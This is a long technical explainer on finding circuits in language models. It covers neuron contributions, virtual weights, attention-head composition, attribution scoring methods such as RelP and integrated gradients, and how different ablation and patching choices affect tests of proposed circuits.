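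Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and many that lower them. For example, a neuron that fires on medical text could make "patient" less likely. In five versions of GPT-2 medium, promoting neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Pythia models showed much the same pattern. Suppressing neurons were far more active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. The researchers think these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many neurons of both kinds to estimate more reliably whether such a token comes next.

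Direct logit attribution fails for neurons that act through the final normalisation. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-longest weight vectors in the model, yet its write vector favoured no token over any other. When Gurnee and colleagues raised its activation, the final scale $\sigma_f$ rose sharply. This shrank the gaps between the logits, mostly without changing their order, and made the predictions less certain. A calculation that keeps $\sigma_f$ fixed would miss nearly all of this effect.

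The formula used for neuron J also gives the medicine neuron's effect on a later neuron at the same position, with the medicine neuron now as the source. If the weight between them is 0.3, the medicine neuron adds 0.71 to the later neuron's input. That would raise the later neuron's activation from about 0.35 to 1.1 if its input were otherwise 0.5, but would change it almost not at all if its input were otherwise −4.

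Later heads can read the neuron's output through their queries, keys or values. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it could attend to. The dot product of the query and key determines the attention score, and the value is the information the head moves. By changing the query at "injured", the medicine neuron can affect which earlier words a later head attends to from there. Changing the key affects how much attention "injured" gets from later words, and changing the value affects what those words receive from "injured". Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition.

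The neuron's effect through the value is linear when the attention weights are fixed, but its effects through the query and key are nonlinear. If the neuron adds 1 to the score for "doctor", a head that gave "doctor" 20% of its attention will give it 40%, but one that gave it 90% will give it only 96%.

Researchers have found examples of both types. One neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the attention that a head in the next layer gives to the start marker. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution from only that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew, so the neuron normally reduces that output. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found ten neurons that respond at the subject of a sentence and feed the values of a head in a later layer. That head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts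 the verb.

A list of the logits a neuron directly affects can leave out most of what the neuron does. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron in a Pythia model that responds to German text. The neuron affected the model's predictions both directly and through later components. By the end of training, ablating it more than doubled the model's loss on a set of German three-token sequences. This harm came from the indirect route, because later neurons combine the neuron's "this is German" signal with the specific tokens.

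### Why a large weight may never matter

The 0.4 between neuron J and the medicine neuron is what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. It is calculated by multiplying J's write vector by the medicine neuron's read vector, and is not itself one of the model's parameters. Researchers would like to find circuits from virtual weights alone because these weights apply to every input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one sentence. Researchers can't tell from that sentence alone whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, but they might be able to tell from the weights.

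The simplest use of this idea is to multiply a read vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives a ranking of the words that would activate the unit most directly. For one transcoder feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". For the medicine neuron, the ranking might show that "surgeon" contributes more than "injured". It could still miss some words, because it leaves out GPT-2's many first- and second-layer neurons that fire on a single word, which Gurnee and colleagues think act as an extension of the embedding.

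However, a large virtual weight may have no effect on what the model does. Suppose a neuron K, which fires only on Python code, has a weight of 0.6 to the medicine neuron, compared with J's 0.4. On medical text, K's activation is about zero, so it contributes nothing. On Python code, its activation might be 2.0, which adds 1.2 to the medicine neuron's input. But if everything else adds up to −2.7, the total input is −1.5 and the medicine neuron's activation is −0.1, so K never makes it fire.

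Such weights are hard for a model to avoid. The stream has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. The medicine neuron has 18,432 neurons upstream, so their write vectors must overlap with one another. Some will probably also overlap with the medicine neuron's read vector, even if the connection serves no purpose. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the best match among 18,432 random directions would be about four times that by chance. Training only has to prevent overlaps that harm predictions, and an overlap between neurons that are never active together does no harm.

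*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows this in a trained model. The transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed number. It can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The other paths through the model favour different tokens and together outweigh it.

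A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's predictions would change without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The top two went to "T" and "E", in that order, and both are plausible continuations.

The researchers then rewrote the whole model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Using size to choose which weights to delete raised the loss much more. But large weights are not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connected it to the expected punctuation and character fragments, and they improved the model's predictions.

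These weights connect features, tokens and logits in a tiny model, so the percentages may not apply to neurons in GPT-2. Turner and colleagues also report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone tracing the medicine neuron should therefore use the weights to find candidate connections, then check on real text whether both ends are active and whether the contribution is large enough to matter.

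### Attention heads that activate particular neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, searched for connections like the one between head A and the medicine neuron. They studied "next-token neurons", whose write vectors have a large dot product with the embedding of some token, so that the neuron raises that token's logit. In GPT-2 large they took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M they took the top 20 from the last three layers, and in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-1.4B the top 20 from the last four.

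The researchers ran 10,000 texts through each model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. They trimmed each text from the front as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. They then scored each head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's read vector. This is the head's term in the sum above, without the scale. They counted a head as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's. As written, the score also covers heads in the neuron's own layer, which is correct for GPT-2 but not for Pythia, where those heads cannot affect the neuron.

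Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. For a neuron in GPT-2 large that predicts "as", one head was active on "as early as" and "as high as" but not on "such as" or "so long as". A neuron that predicts "number" got its input from one head in phrases like "debuted at number one" and from another in phrases like "passport number". In GPT-2 small, a head activated a "then" neuron in shell scripts. A neuron can therefore have different upstream circuits in different contexts. A medicine neuron, for example, might depend on one head in clinical notes and another in news stories.

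To find out how common this was, Neo and colleagues looked at heads that were active on between a quarter and three quarters of a neuron's texts. They gave GPT-4 the active and inactive texts and asked it to describe the difference. GPT-4 then used the description to predict whether the head would be active on ten new texts. The score averages the accuracy of GPT-4's "active" and "inactive" predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score in GPT-2 large was 0.575.

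The scores were significantly better than the random baseline in every model, and they tended to be lower for randomly chosen late neurons. But 0.575 is only slightly better than guessing, so the clear examples are probably a minority. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's limitations. For instance, it couldn't describe heads that respond to repeated phrases, because each text repeats a different phrase.

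Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on texts where the head was active than on texts where it was inactive. The *p*-value was about 0.00001 in GPT-2 small and far lower in the two larger GPT-2 models. But the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. They suggest this may be because other heads do the same job or take over. Zeroing a head also removes everything else it does, so this doesn't show that the effect went through the neuron. Testing that would take path patching, which changes only what one part of the model passes to another.

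All of this concerns the strongest activations of neurons in the last few layers. A medicine neuron in the middle of the network, active over whole passages, may get its input from many heads.

### Growing a graph from one neuron

Once a researcher knows that the medicine neuron depends on "doctor" through head A, they can ask what was in the stream at "doctor". Dunefsky and colleagues carry the read vector backwards by multiplying it by the transpose of the head's value-output matrix and by the attention weight. The dot product of the resulting vector with the stream at "doctor" is head A's 1.20. Because that stream is also a sum, the 1.20 splits in the same way. The embedding of "doctor" might supply 0.9, a second-layer neuron 0.4 and everything else −0.1.

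Tracing back through neuron J requires an approximation because of GELU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Treating this multiplier as a constant makes the neuron linear, so researchers can divide its activation among its inputs. Arora and colleagues do the equivalent for the Swish function in Llama. For the medicine neuron, the multiplier is 0.992, so head A's share of the activation is 1.49. Removing head A lowered the activation by 1.65. This drop estimates what would happen without the head, whereas the share divides up the activation that occurred.

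Each step brings in far more parts than the last. The medicine neuron has 18,432 neurons in earlier layers, and about 142 million paths reach it through two of them in different layers, without counting any attention heads. Paths end at embeddings and biases, which have nothing upstream, but by then there are too many paths to read, so researchers need a rule for what to leave out.

At each step, Dunefsky and colleagues keep the *N* largest contributors, extend each path by one part and keep the *N* best paths. After a set number of steps, they merge the paths into one graph without counting shared stretches twice. They can also add nodes for the transcoders' errors and for the paths they left out. Arora and colleagues instead keep every neuron whose score is at least 0.5% of the total value of the model's top logits. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this left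 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful.

The rule affects what the circuit looks like. With *N* = 3, the first step of the medicine neuron's graph would include head A, the embedding and neuron J. With *N* = 1, it would include only head A, and the neuron would seem to depend entirely on context. Any rule that keeps the largest parts also discards small ones that may matter together. For example, a hundred neurons contributing 0.01 each would together add more to the input than neuron J does, but the rule would discard them all.

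The choice is even harder when tracing forwards. The upstream contributions add up to 2.4, so a researcher can calculate what fraction of the input the graph covers. Downstream contributions have no such total, because every later part reads the same write vector without using it up. At its own position, the medicine neuron feeds 15,360 later neurons and 60 later heads, and heads at later words can also read from "injured". Its contribution to each part matters only if that part is active and in turn affects the prediction, so researchers usually trace forwards to a logit chosen in advance.

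*Circuit Tracing*, a blog post on Dunefsky and colleagues' method, traces the inputs and effects of one feature in a model trained on children's stories. The feature, from a second-layer transcoder, fires on "a" in "Once upon a". Its input traces back to a feature in the first layer and from there to an attention head. The second-layer feature raises the probability of "time". When the blogger switched it on after "This is a", the model predicted "time" with 99% probability.

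## How are thousands of possible connections scored?

The table of contributions to the medicine neuron covered one neuron on one sentence. To build a circuit, researchers need a score for every unit in the model, then a score for each connection between the units they keep. In the most direct method, activation patching, they replace a unit's activation with its value on another text and measure how much the output changes.

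Each patch needs its own run of the model. "The doctor examined the injured" is six tokens long, counting the start marker, so GPT-2 small has 221,184 neuron activations to patch. The model has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers at each position. At 100 runs a second, patching the neurons would take 37 minutes, and patching the pairs at a single position would take 72 days.

Even this would miss some effects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that the combined effect of a network's parts can differ from the sum of their separate effects, so a complete account would require patching every subset of them. Patching every subset of 40 units would take about a trillion runs.

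Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search in 2023 with the algorithm ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery). It goes through a model's connections one at a time, patches each one and deletes it if the output barely changes. Researchers mostly used it on whole attention heads and MLP layers, which keeps the number of runs manageable. But a circuit made of whole layers can't show which of a layer's 3,072 neurons matter.

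### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effects of all the patches at once. It uses gradients. The gradient for a unit is the rate at which the output changes when the unit's activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all units. If $x$ is the text of interest, $x'$ is the comparison text and $m$ is the quantity to explain, the score of a unit $v$ is

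$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}$$

Suppose the medicine neuron has an activation of 2.38 on "The doctor examined the injured" and 0.73 on "The referee examined the injured", a difference of 1.65. Let $m$ be the logit of "patient" minus the logit of "car", and suppose $m$ rises by 0.6 for each unit of the neuron's activation. The score is then 1.65 × 0.6 = 0.99. This matches the neuron's real direct effect on $m$ if the final normalisation scale stays the same, because the rest of the direct route from the neuron to the logits is linear.

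Researchers without a comparison text can use zero in place of $v(x')$. The score then includes everything the unit contributes, even the part that would be the same for any English sentence.

Most routes through a model are not linear, so the estimate gets worse as the change gets larger. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a blog post based on about 20 hours of experiments, reports this for neurons in Gemma 2 2B. The author used the score to choose 100 neurons and shifted their activations towards the values they had on another prompt. This moved the logits by 11.06 in favour of the desired answer, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen neurons. The score was therefore good at finding influential neurons, but it overestimated their combined effect when the author changed many of them, although its predictions were accurate for a few. The post covers only one model and a few kinds of prompt.

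### When the gradient misses the effect

An estimate for a single connection can also be badly wrong. Suppose an earlier neuron has an activation of 0 on the referee sentence and 4 on the doctor sentence, and connects to a later GELU neuron with a weight of 1. Everything else contributes −3 to the later neuron's input, so that input rises from −3 to 1. The later neuron's activation then rises by about 0.85, from −0.004 to 0.841.

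At −3, GELU is almost flat, with a gradient of −0.012. Multiplying this by the input change of 4 predicts an output change of −0.05. A researcher who took the gradient on the referee sentence would therefore discard the connection that turns the neuron on. At an input of 1, the gradient is 1.08, which predicts a change of 4.33, five times too large.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the path between the two values:

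$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v\,=\,v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$$

With four steps, the later neuron's input takes the values −2, −1, 0 and 1. The gradients there are −0.085, −0.083, 0.500 and 1.083, which average 0.354. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.41. More steps bring the estimate closer to the true change:

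| Steps | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| True change | 0.85 |

Every step needs another backward pass. The estimate is too high because the formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, where this curve is usually steeper. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step would give 0.83 with only four steps.

Researchers also differ in whether they move only the activation they are scoring along the path or move the whole input gradually from one sentence to the other. As Arora and colleagues point out, the second method usually multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the unit's activation. This is accurate only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate, which isn't true of a neuron that stays off for most of the path and then turns on.

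### What RelP freezes

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that has the same output on the current text, by holding part of the calculation fixed:

| Operation | What it does | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
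| Normalisation | Divides the stream vector by a scale | The scale |
| Swish | Multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input | That number |
| Attention | Takes a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens so far | The attention weights |

The same treatment works for GELU, as in the trace back through neuron J. The model still runs normally, and only the backward pass uses the linear version:

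$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}$$

Gated neurons require one more rule because they multiply two inputs. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3 and the fixed Swish multiplier is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.28 both times, so the two scores add up to twice the activation. This doubling would happen at every gated layer, so a path through five of them would get 32 times the score it should. RelP's half rule divides the gradient by two at each multiplication, which gives each input a score of 2.64. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated neurons, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

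If the baseline is zero and the model has no bias terms, as in Llama, the scores at each layer then add up to the quantity being explained. Arora and colleagues call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.

Scores that add up to a neuron's activation do not necessarily predict the effect of a patch. In the GELU example, the multiplier at an input of 1 is 0.84, so RelP gives the earlier neuron a score of 3.37 and everything else −2.52. These scores sum to the later neuron's activation of 0.84. But patching the earlier neuron changes that activation by only 0.85, and integrated gradients with ten steps comes much closer to this change. According to Arora, Acharya and colleagues, a theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues published in 2024 shows more generally that linear attribution methods whose scores add up in this way can do no better than random guessing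 at inferring how a model responds to local changes.

The case for RelP is therefore mostly empirical. Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching on 100 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They tested eight models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. RelP matched activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

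RelP's advantage over attribution patching is less clear on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for circuit-finding methods. There, Arora and colleagues scored connections between whole heads and layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The two methods tied on average, although they describe RelP as the best-performing method. RelP did better on two of the five tasks, worse on two, and tied on the fifth.

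### Scoring connections and choosing a target

To score an edge, researchers replace the logits with the activation of a later unit. For a source $s$ and a target $t$, the RelP edge score with a baseline of zero is

$$E(s \to t) = v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t^{\text{linear}}}{\partial v_s}$$

The target can be any neuron. If a researcher chooses the medicine neuron at "injured", one backward pass scores every earlier unit at every position. Neuron J, which contributed 0.8 to the medicine neuron's input, gets a score of 0.79, which is 0.8 times GELU's multiplier of 0.992 on that sentence.

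If the target neuron is inactive, it is better to explain its input than its activation. GELU multiplies an input of −3 by about 0.001, so every edge score for the activation would be close to zero, even for a head that was keeping the neuron off.

An edge score is in units of the target's activation, so researchers can't directly compare edges that lead to different neurons. Arora and colleagues convert it into an attribution flow, the part of the final output that passes along the edge:

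$$\text{Flow}(s \to t) = \frac{E(s \to t)}{v_t} \times \text{RelP}(v_t)$$

The medicine neuron directly added 1.43 to the difference between "patient" and "car". Its inputs share this amount in proportion to their contributions:

| Source | Share of the neuron's input | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 62.5% | 0.89 |
| Embedding of "injured" | 37.5% | 0.54 |
| Neuron J | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| Bias and everything else | −33.3% | −0.48 |
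| Total | 100% | 1.43 |

Dividing by $v_t$ also handles gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. If such a neuron helps the right answer with an activation of −2, a source that makes its activation more negative gets a positive flow.

A graph can also count the same influence twice. If half of neuron J's 0.8 comes from head A, then 0.4 of head A's effect on the medicine neuron's input passes through J, and head A's total effect is 1.9. A graph that gives the edge from head A a weight of 1.9 and also includes the edges into and out of J counts the 0.4 twice.

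To prevent this, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP layer between the source and the target. The backward pass then treats the neurons in those layers as constants, and only the direct 1.5 remains. They don't stop the gradient at attention heads, because their circuits contain only neurons. Their "direct effect" therefore includes influence that heads carry from one word to another, as well as influence through the residual stream alone.

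Each target needs its own backward pass, so researchers normally choose the most important neurons first and then score only the edges between them.

### The agreement benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested these methods on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose the right form of a verb after a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars". They used Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a small model. It has 8 billion parameters and about 459,000 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

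The benchmark has four sentence templates. For each one, the researchers scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the activations of all the others with averages, and tested this circuit on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This means that the circuit alone preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing the circuit eliminated almost all of it.

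The researchers did not score or replace the attention heads, which kept working throughout. The 200 neurons therefore do not fully explain how the model finds the subject and carries its number to the verb.

The researchers also built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. When they scored both kinds of unit with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the feature circuits. RelP closed this gap. It helped features from MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those from the residual stream. This suggests that part of the apparent advantage of learned features came from a scoring method less suited to neurons. Neurons were also competitive in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

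RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when the researchers gave it only one sentence from each pair and used a baseline of zero. This matters for medical text, most of which has no natural counterpart that differs in a single word.

The edges were much less sparse. The researchers took the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them on each example, and removed the edges with the smallest flows. RelP with stopped gradients did better than both RelP without them and integrated gradients, but it needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. Unlike 200 neurons, that is too many for a person to read through. The researchers describe 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, although it is 20% of the maximum they give.

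### The Dallas–Texas–Austin circuit

Arora and colleagues then asked whether neuron circuits make sense to a person. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic had earlier found such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features.

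The researchers explained the sum of the five highest logits, with a baseline of zero. They first excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. These neurons are always active, so they get high scores without revealing anything about the question.

The researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas graph and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'".

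To test each group, the researchers multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. For five of the six groups, all except "state", this changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of a different state. They chose a separate multiplier for each group, which makes it easier to find an effect than using the same one for all.

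A test of a single neuron is more convincing because it covers the whole dataset. The highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions by multiplying the neuron's activation by numbers from 0 to 2.

These results support the two-step explanation, but they leave out most of the circuit. More than 200 of the 257 neurons are not in any group, and the 23 don't show whether the others do something coherent.

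The addition experiment shows that an important neuron can also have an unhelpful description. On 10,000 sums, one neuron's score separated answers ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). Its automatic description mentions only the word "and" before lists. The researchers found this neuron by comparing scores with the correct answers, and could not have found it by reading descriptions.

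### Grouping units automatically

Sorting units into groups by hand can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B, which is not a small model either. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into named groups. This cost about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features.

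They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about states and half about countries. It found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini had not put in a group.

GPT-5 mini's input also included the question, so the model could have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas to name a group "Texas" on weak evidence. The researchers instructed it to base names only on the descriptions. In a direct test of the groups, suppressing the intermediate group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activation made that answer more likely.

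Patel and colleagues also ran the method on Gemma's neurons, using the same 100 questions. This lets researchers compare neurons with transcoder features without a person deciding which units look meaningful. The 97 applies only to transcoder features, so it doesn't show that neurons are equally easy to group. The method also ignores each unit's layer, position and connections. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

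### Learning the scores

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues proposed learning the scores by gradient descent. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, gives each unit a score $s_v$ that starts at zero. At each training step it picks a random circuit size $k$ and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$:

$$\alpha_v = \sigma(s_v + c_k), \qquad \sum_v \alpha_v = k$$

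Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c_k$ is the number that makes the weights add up to $k$. For example, if four units have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2 and $k$ is 2, then $c_k$ is 0 and the weights are 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12. A weight of 1 leaves a unit's activation unchanged, a weight of 0 replaces it with the value from the comparison text, and a weight in between mixes the two. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving the right answer. Increasing $k$ increases every weight, so each circuit is contained in the next larger one.

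The researchers prove that the first update of this training is, on average, a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later updates differ because they measure each unit's effect while other units are already being replaced, which lets the method account for some of the interactions that separate scores miss.

On the secret test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. The score is roughly the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because they leave out units that favour the wrong one. That is a good result if the aim is to find units that support the right answer,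 but it doesn't mean the circuits behave like the model.

The researchers acknowledge this problem and add that the score depends mostly on large circuits, so they introduced a second measure, compactness, which rewards small circuits that still get the right answer. On this measure, their method was better than integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly worse for others. When they trained it on small circuits more often, it beat integrated gradients, but this lowered its score on the first measure.

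The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did but ranked MLP layers differently. This fits Jafari and colleagues' finding that attribution patching is particularly inaccurate for MLP outputs, and it is a reason to be cautious about gradient scores for neurons. The benchmark includes GPT-2 small, but the researchers ran their neuron-level tests only on Llama.

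### Neurons or learned features?

The main practical argument for using neurons is that they are already part of the model, so researchers don't need to train anything else. Researchers can also trace the same neuron through snapshots saved during training. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders and transcoders introduce.

Learned features also have faults. Arora and colleagues mention splitting, where one concept becomes several narrower features, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. They say earlier work on circuits made of learned features did not compare those circuits with the right neuron baseline.

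The argument for learned features is that people can usually interpret them more easily than neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that in earlier work with learned features, its author could give every active one at least a tentative meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, a single prompt produced hundreds of thousands of nonzero neuron activations, most of which looked random. The neurons with the highest gradient scores had clearer patterns, but the author could often describe only a rough role for them, such as favouring names over common words.

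Arora and colleagues' benchmark results don't settle this disagreement, because they measure how few units a circuit needs, not how well anyone understands those units. The researchers say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

It is also uncertain whether neurons do as well in small, older models. The Llama and Gemma models in these comparisons all have gated neurons, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may be one reason these models' circuits are so sparse. GPT-2 and Pythia don't have gated neurons, and a small model has fewer neurons to share among its concepts.

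Neurons are the natural units for explaining a particular medicine neuron, because a transcoder would replace the neuron's whole layer with learned features and so remove the neuron from the graph. Learned features are more useful for explaining how the model answers a medical question, if it doesn't matter which units the explanation uses.

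## How do ablation and patching test a proposed circuit?

Attribution scores are estimates that researchers calculate while the model runs normally. To test whether a circuit does what its scores suggest, they have to change some activations and measure how the output changes. They can ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears, or ablate everything else and check that the behaviour remains. The results of both tests depend on the values that replace the original activations.

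### Choosing a replacement value

There are five common choices. In the table, the medicine neuron has only two activations, 2.4 when it is on and −0.05 when it is off. It is on for 5% of tokens in a mixed corpus and 80% of tokens in a medical one.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Mixed corpus | Medical corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a dataset | 0.07 | 1.91 |
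| Resampling | Its activation on another text | Usually −0.05 | Usually 2.4 |
| Peak | Its most common activation | −0.05 | 2.4 |
| Optimal | The constant that harms predictions least | Found by training | Found by training |

The last column shows how mean ablation can mislead. If researchers take their averages from medical text, mean ablation leaves the medicine neuron switched on, and they may conclude that it does nothing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the dataset. A medical dataset therefore suits a study of how a model tells cardiology from oncology, but not a study of how it recognises medicine.

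Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation. For a part $v$ of a model $M$, the replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, v = a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. Researchers start from the mean and improve the value by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average. The harm from a random replacement is an average over many constants, and the best constant is at least as good as that average. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses a version that minimises the ordinary prediction loss on the task's dataset. It takes up to 1,000 training steps for each part of the model.

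### Activations the model never meets

An ablation can harm a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later parts of the model need, which is the effect researchers want to measure. Spoofing adds false information. The model may process the text as if it were a different text, or it may receive contradictory signals and respond in a way it never did in training.

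Suppose three neurons respond to English, French and German. On any text, one of them has an activation of 2 and the others have 0. English makes up 40% of the corpus, and the other two languages make up 30% each. Every kind of ablation can produce a combination that no real text produces:

- Zero ablation turns all three neurons off.
- Mean ablation sets them to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so each language seems to be partly present.
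- Resampling each neuron from a different text turns on either none of them or more than one about 55% of the time.
- Peak ablation turns all three off, because each neuron is off on most texts.
- Optimal ablation can choose any three numbers, including ones the neurons never take.

Resampling all three from the same text avoids an impossible combination. But if that text is French and the original is English, the rest of the model still processes English words.

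Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small by ablating attention heads and whole MLP layers one at a time. Their prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median part, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. All four methods remove all the information the part carried about the input, so the researchers attribute the extra harm to spoofing. By that reasoning, almost nine tenths of the harm from zero-ablating a typical part did not come from losing that information.

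Zero ablation also ranked the parts' importance differently from a reference ranking. The researchers made the reference ranking by replacing each part's activation with its value on the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation. They expected each neuron to have a resting value, usually near zero, and thought that moving it far from that value would add noise. To test this, they ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads. The table shows next-token accuracy in Mistral 7B after they ablated half of these neurons:

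| Ablation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Peak | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Resampling | 17.9% to 27.0% |

Resampling did so badly partly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Researchers who test circuits normally take them from a similar sentence, which should disrupt the model less. Peak ablation was not always the best method. Ablating 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, left accuracy at 6.4% with peak ablation and 11.2% with zero ablation.

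Pochinkov and colleagues avoided MLP neurons because their activation function treats positive and negative inputs differently. For a GELU neuron that is usually off, such as the medicine neuron on mixed text, the peak of the activation distribution is close to zero, so peak and zero ablation would probably give similar results.

### Patching a neuron or a single connection

Activation patching is resampling with a carefully chosen second text. It takes three runs. Suppose researchers want to know why the model prefers "patient" to "car" after "The doctor examined the injured", and they measure the difference between the two logits:

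1. They run the doctor sentence normally. The difference is 4.0.
2. They run "The referee examined the injured" and save the activations. The difference is 1.5, and the medicine neuron's activation is 0.73.
3. They run the doctor sentence again, but with the medicine neuron set to 0.73 instead of 2.38. The difference is 2.8.

The patch removes 1.2 of the 2.5 difference between the two sentences, or 48%. The neuron's direct effect on the logits accounts for 0.99 of that 1.2, so the other 0.21 must have passed through later parts of the model.

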